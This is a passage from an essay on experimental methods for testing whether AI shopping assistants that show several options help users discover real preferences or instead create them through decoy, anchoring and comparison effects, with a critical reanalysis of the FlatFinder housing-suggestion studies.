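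People also overestimated how fully they had described their preferences. For articles, they rated the completeness of their descriptions at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 before seeing the new cases, but only 3.9 afterward. One participant wrote that a valid address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

Of the six methods, the invented cases come closest to showing users options, although participants saw them one at a time and couldn't compare them. The bigger limitation is that the score doesn't separate preferences people couldn't have stated from ones they knew about but hadn't mentioned. If GPT-4 asks about cooking and the user says they love it, predictions improve even if the user already knew they loved it.

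Later work has tied choices to real money. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices. One randomly drawn decision determined each person's bonus. The AI predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person.

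Participants wrote their instructions after making the first 13 choices, and could look back at those choices while writing. So even people who had just compared 13 pairs of options left out things that their choices revealed. When Claude wrote the description from the same choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so most of the missing information could have been put into words. Perhaps people couldn't find the words, or perhaps they didn't try very hard, as their instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. Either way, an experimenter who looks only at the lists people write may underestimate what the options brought out.

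To apply this test to laptops, the experimenter gives a program each person's first list and, separately, their final list. From each list, the program predicts the person's choices between pairs of laptops they have never seen. If predictions from the final list are more accurate, and the improvement is larger than in the group that was only asked again, the options brought out something that guides choices. A preference created by the display could also pass the test, at least for a while.

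Several details matter here:

- Many pairs are uninformative because both lists predict the same choice. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which tested models of people's preferences on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, had participants rate predictions on pairs where two models disagreed. For the laptop user, a light machine with a small screen against a heavy one with a big screen would be such a pair.
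- Adding "prefers a light laptop" to anybody's list may improve predictions if nearly everyone prefers light laptops. The experimenter can check by adding one participant's new preferences to another participant's first list. Only the improvement beyond that is personal.
- People who have just written "light" may choose light machines in order to look consistent. Ellis and Huang reduced this risk by not telling participants that their later choices would be used to score the AI.
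- A reason given with each choice helps to show whether the new preference was behind it. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared 15 pairs of emails, chose which one they would rather have AI draft, and explained each choice.

### Asking the user to give something up

A new preference could predict choices and still be weak, because even a user who only slightly prefers light laptops will choose the lighter of two otherwise equal machines. An experimenter can measure the preference's strength by finding how much more the user would pay to satisfy it. Neither Saracay and colleagues nor Li and colleagues did this.

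Suppose each participant has a small chance of winning $1,000 to spend on a laptop, and winners keep whatever they don't spend. Everyone chooses between two versions of the same laptop, one that weighs 1.8 kilograms and costs $850 and one that weighs 1.2 kilograms and costs $910. Someone who wrote "light" to be polite will probably choose the heavier one and keep the extra $60. But someone who really prefers a light laptop may make the same choice if the lower weight is worth only $20 to them, so offering several prices would be more informative than offering one.

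The two groups of 100 people from the start of the section might produce these results:

| | Saw three laptops | Only asked again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences added per person | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Added preferences rated at least 6 out of 9 a week later | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct predictions from the first list | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Correct predictions from the final list | 75% | 69% | 6 points |
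| People who newly mention weight | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| People who newly mention weight and pay $60 for it | 18 | 7 | 11 |

The group that saw the laptops listed more preferences, but more than half of the difference comes from preferences that people don't consider important a week later. The remaining extra preferences seem useful, since that group's final lists predict unseen choices better.

The fair comparison in the last two rows counts everyone who was randomly assigned, and it shows that the options led 11 more people per 100 to discover that they wanted a lighter laptop and give up $60 to get it (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Among only the people who newly mention weight, 60% pay for it in the laptop group and 70% in the other. That gap isn't evidence that the options did harm, because the percentages compare different kinds of people. The ten who thought of weight without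 seeing a laptop probably cared about it more than most, while seeing the laptops also led people who cared only a little to mention it.

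## Telling a discovered preference from one the options created

In the invented results above, seeing three laptops led 11 more people per 100 to say they wanted a lighter machine and to pay $60 for it, but that doesn't show that they discovered something about themselves. One of them may walk to clients' offices every day and have realised, on seeing a 1.1-kilogram laptop, that weight matters. Another may work at the same desk all year and want a light machine only because two of the three on the screen were light, which made the third look clumsy. Both left weight off their first list and put it on their second, so they count the same in a tally of preferences, even though the desk worker has paid $60 for something they will hardly notice.

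### When a third option changes the choice between two others

A decoy is an option clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than another. Suppose a shop sells one six-pack of beer for $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and another for $2.60 with a rating of 70. It then adds a third, also $1.80, with a rating of 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the new beer, but it makes the first one look better. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices like this in six product categories. On average, adding a decoy raised the share choosing the option it favoured by about 9 percentage points. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%.

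Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The favoured options' share fell only 3 percentage points, from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller difference to students repeating their earlier choices. For the same reason, an experimenter who shows the same person two different sets of laptops will probably underestimate how much the set affects the choice.

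An option can also become more popular because it is in the middle, which is known as the compromise effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this on 372 students. A calculator with 16 functions was chosen by 48% of them when it appeared between a simpler model and a more complex one, but by only 26% when it was the simplest of three. Across five product categories, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Adding a closer but shabbier apartment to a list raised the share choosing the apartment now in the middle from 50% to 66%, even though nobody could rent the added one. An assistant that includes a sold-out laptop in a comparison might therefore change what people buy.

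Simonson printed the full market range next to each attribute, so students already had much of the information they could have learned from the third option about what is normal on the market. This weakens the innocent explanation that the third option affected their choices by informing them about the market.

Asking a chatbot for help may make people more susceptible to decoys. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that studies behaviour, tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and US and reported the results in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125. The decoy lowered the share choosing the $59 subscription by about 10 percentage points among people without AI, and by about 30 among those who had to consult a chatbot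 before answering.

BIT's user testing suggests a reason. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. When the decoy was absent, the chatbot could describe the bundle's price as a trick, which made the cheap option look better. This fits the regression results, in which the chatbot lowered the cheap option's share by about 13 points with the decoy and raised it by about 7 points without it.

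Without AI, the decoy didn't increase the bundle's share at all, and the share the cheap subscription lost must have gone to the decoy. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly show that AI strengthens the classic effect. Also, only 70% of people who had to use the chatbot finished the study, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT calculated that some of its results could shrink a lot or even reverse under worst-case assumptions about who left. Still, the experiment gives little reason to hope that an assistant's commentary will cancel the influence of the options it shows.

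### How the best laptop can lose to the one beside it

An assistant can also mislead people with options that are all good. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, show this in a mathematical model of shoppers who pay too much attention to whatever differs most between two products. If prices differ proportionally more than quality does, the shopper gives price its full weight but multiplies the value of quality by a number δ between 0.5 and 1:

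true gain = value − price

apparent gain = δ × value − price

The assistant in the model knows exactly what each shopper values and shortlists the two products with the highest true gain, regardless of how they will look next to each other. In an invented example with δ = 0.8, a shop first shows only an excellent laptop and a basic one. The assistant then replaces the basic laptop with a good one from another seller, and competition lowers the price of the excellent one by $20.

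| | Value to the shopper | Price | True gain | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** excellent | $1,500 | $920 | $580 | $280 |
| **Before:** basic | $600 | $300 | $300 | $180 |
| **After:** excellent | $1,500 | $900 | $600 | $300 |
| **After:** good | $1,200 | $650 | $550 | $310 |

The shopper used to buy the excellent laptop and gain $580. Now they buy the good one and gain $550, even though the excellent laptop is cheaper than before and the assistant ranked it first. If asked why, they might sincerely answer that price matters most to them.

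In the model, shoppers as a group still gain when the shop originally stocks only the best and worst of the three products, because prices fall and some people move up from the worst one. Guo and colleagues have no experimental data, so the model shows that the problem can occur but not how often. It suggests testing for this by keeping the top-ranked laptop fixed and randomly varying the one beside it.

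### Anchors and swapped choices

People's judgments can shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, and those with higher digits tended to offer more. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) cites the study but also cites papers from 2012 and 2014 that challenge it, so a price on a screen may not always have a large effect. The laptop user might ask for "under 1.3 kilograms" only because they saw a 1.2-kilogram machine a minute earlier.

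BIT also tested anchoring, but with a factual question. Participants first said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, a figure they knew was random. They then gave their own estimate. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher after the larger figure than after the smaller one. With the chatbot, it was only about 2,000 higher. But a chatbot can supply the correct answer to this question, about 9,900, while there is no correct answer for it to supply about how heavy a laptop a particular person should be willing to carry.

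People can also adopt a preference because someone tells them it is theirs. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later experiments, people who had been handed the rejected face became more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again.

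So a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a user discovered a preference. The desk worker who bought the light laptop can probably explain why weight matters as well as the one who walks to clients. An assistant that wrongly summarises a user as "looking for something light" might also create that preference, although experiments with faces and card tricks are quite different from shopping with a chatbot.

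### Liking an option because one chose it

Psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. If this happens with laptops, someone who picks the lighter one almost at random may soon care about weight.

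Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings would move apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone's ratings vary a little from day to day, averaging 7.4 out of 10 for a light laptop and 6.6 for a heavy one. Today they happen to give both a 7. When they have to choose, they will probably pick the light one, because they like it slightly more. When they rate the laptops again, the light one's rating will tend to rise towards 7.4 and the heavy one's will tend to fall towards 6.6. The choice helps the researcher predict these changes, but it doesn't cause them.

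The same mistake can occur in simpler experiments. In one, four-year-olds who had rated three things equally chose A over B, then chose between B and the third thing, C. They picked B 37% of the time. Children whose preferences never changed would pick B about a third of the time, because choosing A over B leaves three of the six possible orders of preference (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B ranks above C in only one of them. The result would suggest that rejecting B made the children like it less only if the expected rate were half.

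Chen and Risen then measured the artefact. They asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it, when the choice could no longer affect the rankings. The researchers added the number of places the chosen print rose to the number the rejected one fell. This total averaged 2.20 places for people who chose before re-ranking and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards, which is not a significant difference. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

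*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reproduced the artefact in a simulation with stable preferences. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) found an error in the theorem that Chen and Risen had offered as proof. But the result with the prints doesn't depend on the theorem, since the ratings of people who hadn't chosen yet moved apart too.

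Later researchers removed the artefact in two main ways. Some added a group that chooses only after the second rating, as Chen and Risen did, and subtracted that group's result. Others made sure the choice couldn't reflect what people liked. In one such experiment, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, when the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. They later raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice.

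With these corrections the effect gets smaller but doesn't disappear. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of studies that mostly lacked the correction. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and found an average of 0.40. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They randomly made one lottery obviously better or worse than an alternative, so that people would choose or reject it for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Having chosen or rejected it made no difference to how often people later chose it over a third lottery. The effect is probably real for things like prints and holidays, where people can find new reasons to like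 what they have, weak or absent where the payoffs are plain, and somewhere in between for a laptop.

When testing whether showing options helps, experimenters should ask people what matters to them after they see the laptops but before they choose one, and should compare the groups as they were randomly assigned. Comparing people who picked the light laptop with people who picked the heavy one would reintroduce the artefact.

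### Showing different people different sets

The best general remedy is to randomise which options people see while making sure that every set reveals the same attribute. If people discover that they want a light laptop, they should do so whether most of the laptops on the screen are light or heavy, whereas a preference created by the set should change with the set. Huber and colleagues used the same logic when they moved the decoy, an option hardly anyone wants, for different groups of students. In Simonson's version of the beer experiment, 31% chose the cheaper beer when there was no decoy, 43% when the decoy favoured it, and 19% when the decoy favoured its rival. This much variation suggests that the preference for the cheaper beer was largely created by the options shown.

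For laptops, the test could work as follows:

1. Make two sets of three laptops, all costing $900. Both include a 1.1-kilogram machine with a 13-inch screen and a 2-kilogram machine with a 16-inch screen, so everyone can see that weight varies and what a lighter laptop gives up. The third laptop weighs 1.2 kilograms in the mostly light set and 1.9 kilograms in the mostly heavy one.
2. Check that no laptop is a decoy. Each lighter machine should have a smaller screen, and the machines should otherwise be alike.
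3. Tell everyone how many laptops of each weight the whole catalogue contains. Otherwise people might reasonably infer from the mostly light set that light laptops are the popular choice.
4. Randomly assign each person to one of the two sets or to a group that sees no laptops. Collect everyone's list of preferences before and after, as in the earlier before-and-after test.
5. Have everyone choose between the same two new laptops, one weighing 1.4 kilograms with a 14-inch screen and one weighing 1.7 kilograms with a 15-inch screen.

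The new pair is essential. If people chose from the set they had seen, the mostly light group would pick light laptops more often even if everyone chose at random, because two of its three laptops are light.

The table gives invented results for three possible patterns. Each figure is the number of people per 100 who newly say they want a light laptop and choose the lighter one from the new pair.

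| Pattern | No laptops | Mostly light set | Mostly heavy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 10 | 31 | 29 |
| Created by the set | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| Some of each | 10 | 38 | 24 |

In the first pattern, seeing either set of laptops adds about 20 people. In the second, the mostly light set adds 30 and the mostly heavy set only 2, so nearly all of the apparent discovery depends on the third laptop. In the last, the mostly heavy set adds 14 and the mostly light set adds 28. An experimenter who tested only the mostly light set would have reported a benefit of roughly 20 to 30 people in all three cases.

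Establishing the first pattern requires a large study. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 31% and 29% runs from about −11 to 15 points, so the set could still have a sizeable effect. A margin of 5 points either way requires about 650 people per group.

Similar totals can also hide differences between individuals. Each person sees only one set, so the 31 and the 29 could be different kinds of people. Perhaps some people follow whatever is most common on the screen and others react against it. To check, the experimenter can ask at the end how often each person carries a laptop. If the preference reflects how people live, those who carry one every day should make up most of the new light-laptop buyers in both groups.

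This test can't detect a preference created by making weight conspicuous, because both sets do that and so both might lead people to overrate it. Another set could keep the 1.1-kilogram and 2-kilogram laptops but make them differ just as sharply in battery life. If far fewer people then ask for a light laptop, weight may have mattered to them mainly because no other difference stood out. They may also care more about battery life, so the experimenter would need to ask how much they would pay for a lighter laptop and for a longer battery life.

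### If there was no preference to discover

Someone who thinks people construct their preferences while choosing could object that the desk worker had no opinion about laptop weight before seeing the laptops, so the mostly light set didn't distort anything. On this view, no set is neutral, and the worker would have formed a different preference if shown the mostly heavy set.

The objection has some merit, particularly for attributes people have never thought about. But the randomised-set test is still useful, because it works without an earlier preference to compare with. Suppose 40 in 100 people want a light laptop after seeing one set of options, and 12 in 100 do after seeing the other. Whoever picks the third laptop can then change what 28 people in 100 want. That matters to users even if they had no preference beforehand, and it matters more if the company choosing the options earns money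 from the sale.

Participants can also judge for themselves how the options influenced them. After the experiment, the researcher could tell them that others saw a different third laptop, show it to them, and let them revise what they wrote. Suppose the average weight limit is 1.3 kilograms after the mostly light set and 1.7 after the mostly heavy one. If both groups then settle near 1.4, their preference no longer depends on which set they saw first, and the new limit is a more defensible standard than either of the original two. However, showing all the laptops side by side has its own distortions, and people may settle on a middle value simply because it is in the middle.

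If Fischhoff and colleagues are right that people build preferences from stable values, someone who hates carrying things should end up wanting a light laptop more often than someone who never leaves their desk. Researchers can test that without assuming either had a weight limit in mind at the start. They can also ask people for their preference again weeks later, when the three laptops are no longer on the screen.

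## Measuring whether people choose better

Someone who discovers a real preference for light laptops may still choose badly, by buying the lightest one shown and overlooking its short battery life. To test whether showing three laptops leads to better purchases than recommending one, an experimenter needs a standard for a good choice. Some standards require almost no assumptions about what the user wants, but they can detect only large mistakes. Detecting smaller ones requires measuring what the user wants, which is hard if showing options changes it.

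### Options that are worse in every respect

An option is dominated if another one is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If a shop lists a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory for $900 and the same laptop with 8 gigabytes for $950, the second is dominated. An experimenter can count buying it as a mistake without asking buyers about their preferences.

In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered a trial whose primary outcome is whether people choose better. Each participant makes 20 choices between two lotteries, with real money at stake. Ten pairs have a neutral layout. In the other ten, the experimenters apply a marketing technique to one of the lotteries, such as highlighting or preselecting it. The marketing doesn't change what a lottery pays, so if people choose dominated lotteries more often in the marketed pairs, the marketing has harmed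 them.

The test can detect few poor choices of laptop. In the running example, one laptop is the lightest, one has the biggest screen and one is the cheapest, so none dominates another and any choice passes. The experimenter can add a few dominated laptops to the catalogue, but if 3% of people in each arm buy one, the experimenter learns almost nothing about how well the other 97% chose. The experimenter also has to keep the added laptops out of the three shown on the screen, where they could act as decoys. Finally, the test can compare laptops only on the attributes the experimenter has recorded. A buyer might prefer to pay $50 more for a laptop with less memory because it comes in green, but if colour wasn't recorded, the test would count that choice as a mistake.

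Counting dominated choices gives a $5 mistake the same weight as a $500 one. Money left on the table measures the size of the mistake, which is how much more a buyer could have saved or earned by taking an equivalent option. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* describes an experiment that suits this measure. Participants set up a savings plan and choose between two providers whose funds track the same index but charge different fees. The amount a person invests determines which provider leaves them with more money, whatever the market does, so participants can't get the answer right just by remembering a provider's name.

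The measure works there because the two funds differ only in their fees, but laptops seldom differ only in price. In an experiment described in ProMarket, people who relied on ChatGPT for shopping advice tended to spend more, even when they didn't get higher-quality products. The extra spending may well be waste, but only if the measure of quality covers what the shoppers cared about. Someone who pays $100 extra for a lighter laptop hasn't wasted the money just because the quality score leaves out weight.

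### Shortfall under a measured utility function

To compare laptops that differ in several ways, the experimenter can estimate what each feature is worth to the user. One way is to have the user choose between many pairs of imaginary laptops and work out which dollar values fit the choices best. Suppose the estimates for one user are $1,000 for any working laptop, $60 for every 100 grams below 2 kilograms, $50 for every inch of screen above 13, and $200 for a new machine. The utility of laptop *a* is then

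*U*(*a*) = 1,000 + 60 × (hundreds of grams below 2 kg) + 50 × (inches above 13) + 200 (if new) − price.

The table applies this formula to the three laptops and subtracts each result from the highest one to get the shortfall. It assumes the refurbished laptop weighs 1.6 kilograms and has a 14-inch screen. The last two columns repeat the calculation with lower values for weight.

| Laptop chosen | Utility | Shortfall | Shortfall if 100 g is worth $40 | Shortfall if 100 g is worth nothing |
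|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 13-inch, $950 | $790 | $0 | $50 | $250 |
| Large, 16-inch, $850 | $500 | $290 | $160 | $0 |
| Refurbished, 14-inch, $550 | $740 | $50 | $0 | $0 |

With the original estimates, the refurbished laptop is slightly worse than the best choice and the large one is much worse. But an error in the estimates could easily change this ranking. If 100 grams is actually worth $40 to this user, the refurbished laptop is the best of the three, and an experimenter who estimated $60 would count the right choice as wrong.

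The last column shows a more serious problem for a test of options. Suppose the experimenter measures utility before the user sees any laptops. The user hasn't thought about weight yet, so their answers imply that it is worth nothing. They then see the three laptops, realise that they carry one to clients every day, and buy the light one. That choice has a shortfall of $250 by the earlier measurement. The more the options bring out hidden preferences, the worse the people who saw them will appear to choose. Researchers face a similar question about when to ask in medical trials that check whether a treatment fits a patient's stated values.

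Measuring preferences first makes more sense when people are unlikely to discover anything new about themselves. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) estimated how much each participant disliked risk and then offered them lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. The utility of winning *c* dollars was *c*^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω is the person's aversion to risk. For someone with ω = 0.5, a 60% chance of $10 is worth the same as a certain $3.60. If they take that gamble instead of a certain $5, their shortfall is $1.40. Scoring by average winnings would count the gamble as the better choice, because it pays $1 more on average.

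One algorithm in the experiment ranked the lotteries purely by the participant's utility, while the other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. After ten rounds with each, participants could pay to raise the chance of getting the one they preferred. On average they would pay something for the utility-only algorithm, but the amount was only weakly related to how much they stood to gain. So asking laptop users what the assistant is worth to them won't show whether it improves their choices.

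Experimenters can also assign people a utility function instead of estimating one. In one task in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants divide a budget between two goods, and a formula determines how much each split is worth. They earn a bonus if they come within 5% of the best split. This removes doubt about the right answer, but participants have no preferences to discover because the experimenter has supplied them.

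### Letting people change their choice

In the switching task, people judge their own choices by reviewing the full list and then deciding whether to swap. Preferences that first come to mind during the review still count, whereas measuring utility beforehand penalises choices based on newly discovered preferences.

The usual reference for this method is *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (Häubl and Trifts, 2000), which tested two tools in a controlled experiment in a simulated online shop. Shoppers told a recommendation agent how important each feature was and what minimum they would accept, and it produced a personal list of products. A comparison table let shoppers line up several products and sort them by any feature. Shoppers with the agent searched less, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. The table also led shoppers to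 consider fewer and better products, but it improved only some measures of decision quality.

Neither tool tries to bring out hidden preferences. The agent relies on the importance that shoppers assign to each feature, so someone who undervalues weight will get a list that gives it too little importance. The experiment shows that software can improve choices by this kind of standard, and that people can search less without making worse purchases. It doesn't show whether unrequested alternatives help.

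In the laptop study's switching task, people may keep a laptop because they are tired of looking, or because choosing it made them like it a little more. Both effects would raise accuracy in every arm and probably shrink the differences between arms. The experimenter can reduce these effects by listing the laptops in random order, without marking the earlier choice, and asking people to choose again from scratch. Those who pick a different laptop can then name the smallest payment for which they would keep the first one. The experimenter can use this amount to estimate how much worse the first choice was, from a small mistake at $10 to a serious one at $300, without having to value every feature.

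The catalogue also has to be small enough for someone to review every item. Reviewing 40 laptops is tedious but possible. Nobody can review the thousands in a real shop, so the "best available" laptop always means the best on the experimenter's list.

### How FlatFinder picks its suggestions

The best-known test of options designed to bring out hidden preferences used FlatFinder, the student-housing tool that Paolo Viappiani, Boi Faltings and Pearl Pu built at a Swiss university. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* describes the test in full. Students state a few preferences, look at six flats, and respond by adding, changing or removing preferences. One version shows the six flats that best match the preferences stated so far, while the other shows the best three matches plus three suggestions.

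The suggestions follow what the designers call the look-ahead principle. A suggestion should have a good chance of becoming the best option if the user states one more preference, but it shouldn't already be the best given what the user has said. The designers assume that people mention a preference only when it could change the result. For example, a student who sees only furnished rooms has no reason to ask for an unfurnished one.

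In their example, a student choosing among seven flats has asked only for low rent. She would also like an unfurnished flat less than ten minutes from the university, but hasn't said so.

| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Chance of becoming best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | Already best |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.125 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.451 |
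| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.494 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

A program that selects for variety would suggest flat 5, which differs from flat 1 in every column. But flat 3 is also an unfurnished apartment, and it is cheaper and closer than flat 5. Only someone who wants to live far away would prefer flat 5's location, and flat 2 is just as far away and costs less. A program that selects for extremes would suggest flat 6, the closest. The student might then conclude that living nearby costs 300 francs more and means renting a furnished place.

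The look-ahead rule suggests flat 4. For each feature the student hasn't mentioned, the program assumes a 50% chance that she has a preference about it. It then estimates δ, the chance that such a preference would put the flat ahead of every flat that currently ranks above it. For flat 4, δ is 0.5 for the type, 0.2 for the distance and 0.5 for the furniture, so the chance that at least one of these makes it the best is

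1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.494.

"Best" here means that no other flat dominates it on the preferences stated so far. This bar is low because the program has no way to measure how much a new preference would matter to the student compared with rent.

In simulations with a catalogue of 100 random items, the rule brought out about 96% of the hidden preferences, compared with 57% for a program that maximised variety and 11% for random suggestions. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the rule assumes people do, always stating a hidden preference when it would make a suggestion the best option. The rule therefore had to be tested on students.

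### What FlatFinder's online users did

In the winter of 2004–05, students looking for housing used FlatFinder on the web, and the server alternated between the two versions. The designers analysed the logs of 63 active users. Those who got suggestions started with 2.23 preferences on average and ended with 3.69, an increase of 1.46. Those who got only the best matches went from 2.39 to 3.04, an increase of 0.64 (the published averages are rounded). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Both groups went through about three rounds of revision, so the larger increase didn't come from extra rounds.

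These students were actually looking for flats, which makes the result more convincing than most laboratory findings about preference counts. Both groups saw six flats at a time, so the difference comes from which flats they saw. But the 63 users were those who went through several rounds of revision. If suggestions affected who gave up early, the two groups may not have been comparable. The designers also could not ask online users whether they had found the right flat.

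### What the 40 students chose

Forty students took part, mostly undergraduates, and 27 of them had already searched for a flat in the area. Each student used the versions with and without suggestions, then read through all 100 available flats and said which was best. Accuracy rose from 45% to 80% in the group that got suggestions second, and fell from 72% to 67% in the group that got them first.

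The authors conclude that suggestions increased decision accuracy "by up to 78%". That is the relative increase from 45% to 80%, a rise of 35 percentage points. The rise also includes whatever the first group gained from searching a second time and from keeping flats it had already found. Eight of the group's 16 correct answers in the second round were flats that students had picked without suggestions.

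The published p-value for this increase, 0.00076, also looks wrong. Ten of the 20 students changed their choice, and eight said the new flat was better. Correct choices rose from nine to 16, so eight students must have switched to the right flat and one away from it. A paired t-test on those counts gives t = 2.67 and a one-sided p of 0.0076. *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, an earlier report of the same study by Pu, Viappiani and Faltings, gives t = −2.6 alongside the 0.00076, so the published p-value probably has an extra zero. The increase is still significant, but it could be due to practice rather than the suggestions.

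A comparison of the two groups in their first round does, assuming that they were alike to begin with.

| First round only | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 45% | 72% |
| Preferences stated | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Rounds of revision | 5.60 | 4.05 |
| Time taken | 8 min 9 s | 7 min 39 s |
| Average rent of chosen flat | 587 francs | 527 francs |

Neither paper tests whether the 27-point difference in accuracy is statistically significant. Such a test requires the number of students in each group. Both papers imply 20, but no whole number of students out of 20 gives 72% or 67%, whereas 13 out of 18 gives 72% and 12 out of 18 gives 67%. For 9 of 20 students against 13 of 18, a standard test gives p ≈ 0.09. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few people, gives p ≈ 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 57 points.

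The count of 18 is also uncertain. Other figures in the papers imply that six students in this group missed their best flat the first time, which would make the count 14 of 20, or 70%, and the p-values 0.11 and 0.20. Whichever count is right, suggestions probably helped, perhaps a great deal, but 40 students were too few to establish this.

Averaging the two rounds also makes the rents hard to interpret. Across both rounds, students chose flats that cost 7% more when they had suggestions. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu take this as a sign that the students were more satisfied, arguing that people pay more only for something they like better. But in the first round, students with suggestions chose flats that were 60 francs cheaper. The rents may depend as much on who was in each group as on how well the students chose.

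The FlatFinder study also didn't compare several options with a single answer. Both versions showed six flats, so the 27 points, if they are real, measure the benefit of well-chosen options over ordinary ones. A companion study, *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al., 2006), suggests that showing any examples may help more than that. It compared tools of this kind with a conventional search form and found that people who responded to examples were almost three times as accurate, with slightly more effort. But a form is closer to a list of questions than to one recommended flat, so this study doesn't compare options with a single answer either.

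### Did the extra preferences cause the better choices?

The designers expected suggestions to work by getting students to state more preferences, which would help the program find better flats. They checked this with a mediation test, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The Sobel test they used multiplies the effect of suggestions on the number of preferences by the effect of that number on accuracy. The product was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.14).

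With 40 people, a test like this will often miss a real effect. But the first-round figures are a stronger reason for doubt. Students with suggestions stated only 0.14 more preferences on average than those without, which can hardly explain why their accuracy was 27 points higher.

The paper also reports that, among students who missed their best flat in the first round, 83% of those who had stated more preferences found it in the second, compared with 45% of those who hadn't (p = 0.04). Those percentages match five of six students and five of 11, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.30. The students who stated more preferences were also probably the ones who had just been given suggestions, which could have helped them in some other way.

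Viappiani, Faltings and Pu think suggestions also led students to state better preferences. For example, someone might replace a vague wish for "an apartment" with "unfurnished", which they had wanted all along. Some students may also have seen the right flat among the suggestions and taken it without stating a new preference. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording where each student's best flat first appeared. If it was usually among the suggestions, the students may just have recognised it, but if it appeared among the best matches after they revised their preferences, the revision probably helped.

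### When the full list is itself misleading

A full-list review shows people many options together, but a person who buys a laptop then uses only that one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) found that people's preferences can reverse between joint evaluation, in which they see two options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which they see only one. Hsee proposed that this happens because some features are hard to judge alone. For example, few buyers know whether a screen brightness of 400 nits is good, but it seems dim when compared with a 500-nit screen.

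*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that this leads to bad choices. People usually compare options when they make predictions and choose, but then experience only the one they chose. They may pay for a difference they never notice again. The buyer of the 500-nit laptop pays $80 more, then works on it for three years without seeing the dimmer screen.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, repeated two of the original experiments. In the first, people imagined selling different numbers of copies of a book. Those who saw the numbers side by side predicted a bigger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies, or 160 and 240, than was found between people who each considered only one number. They didn't similarly exaggerate differences in kind. This matches the original finding, but FORRT's *Distinction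 Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the overall result of the replication as mixed. The effect therefore seems real for differences of degree, but the broader claim about choices is less secure.

If the same holds for laptops, people reading the full list will probably exaggerate how much the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 kilograms matters. They are less likely to exaggerate how much it matters whether a laptop fits in their bag or whether they can replace its memory.

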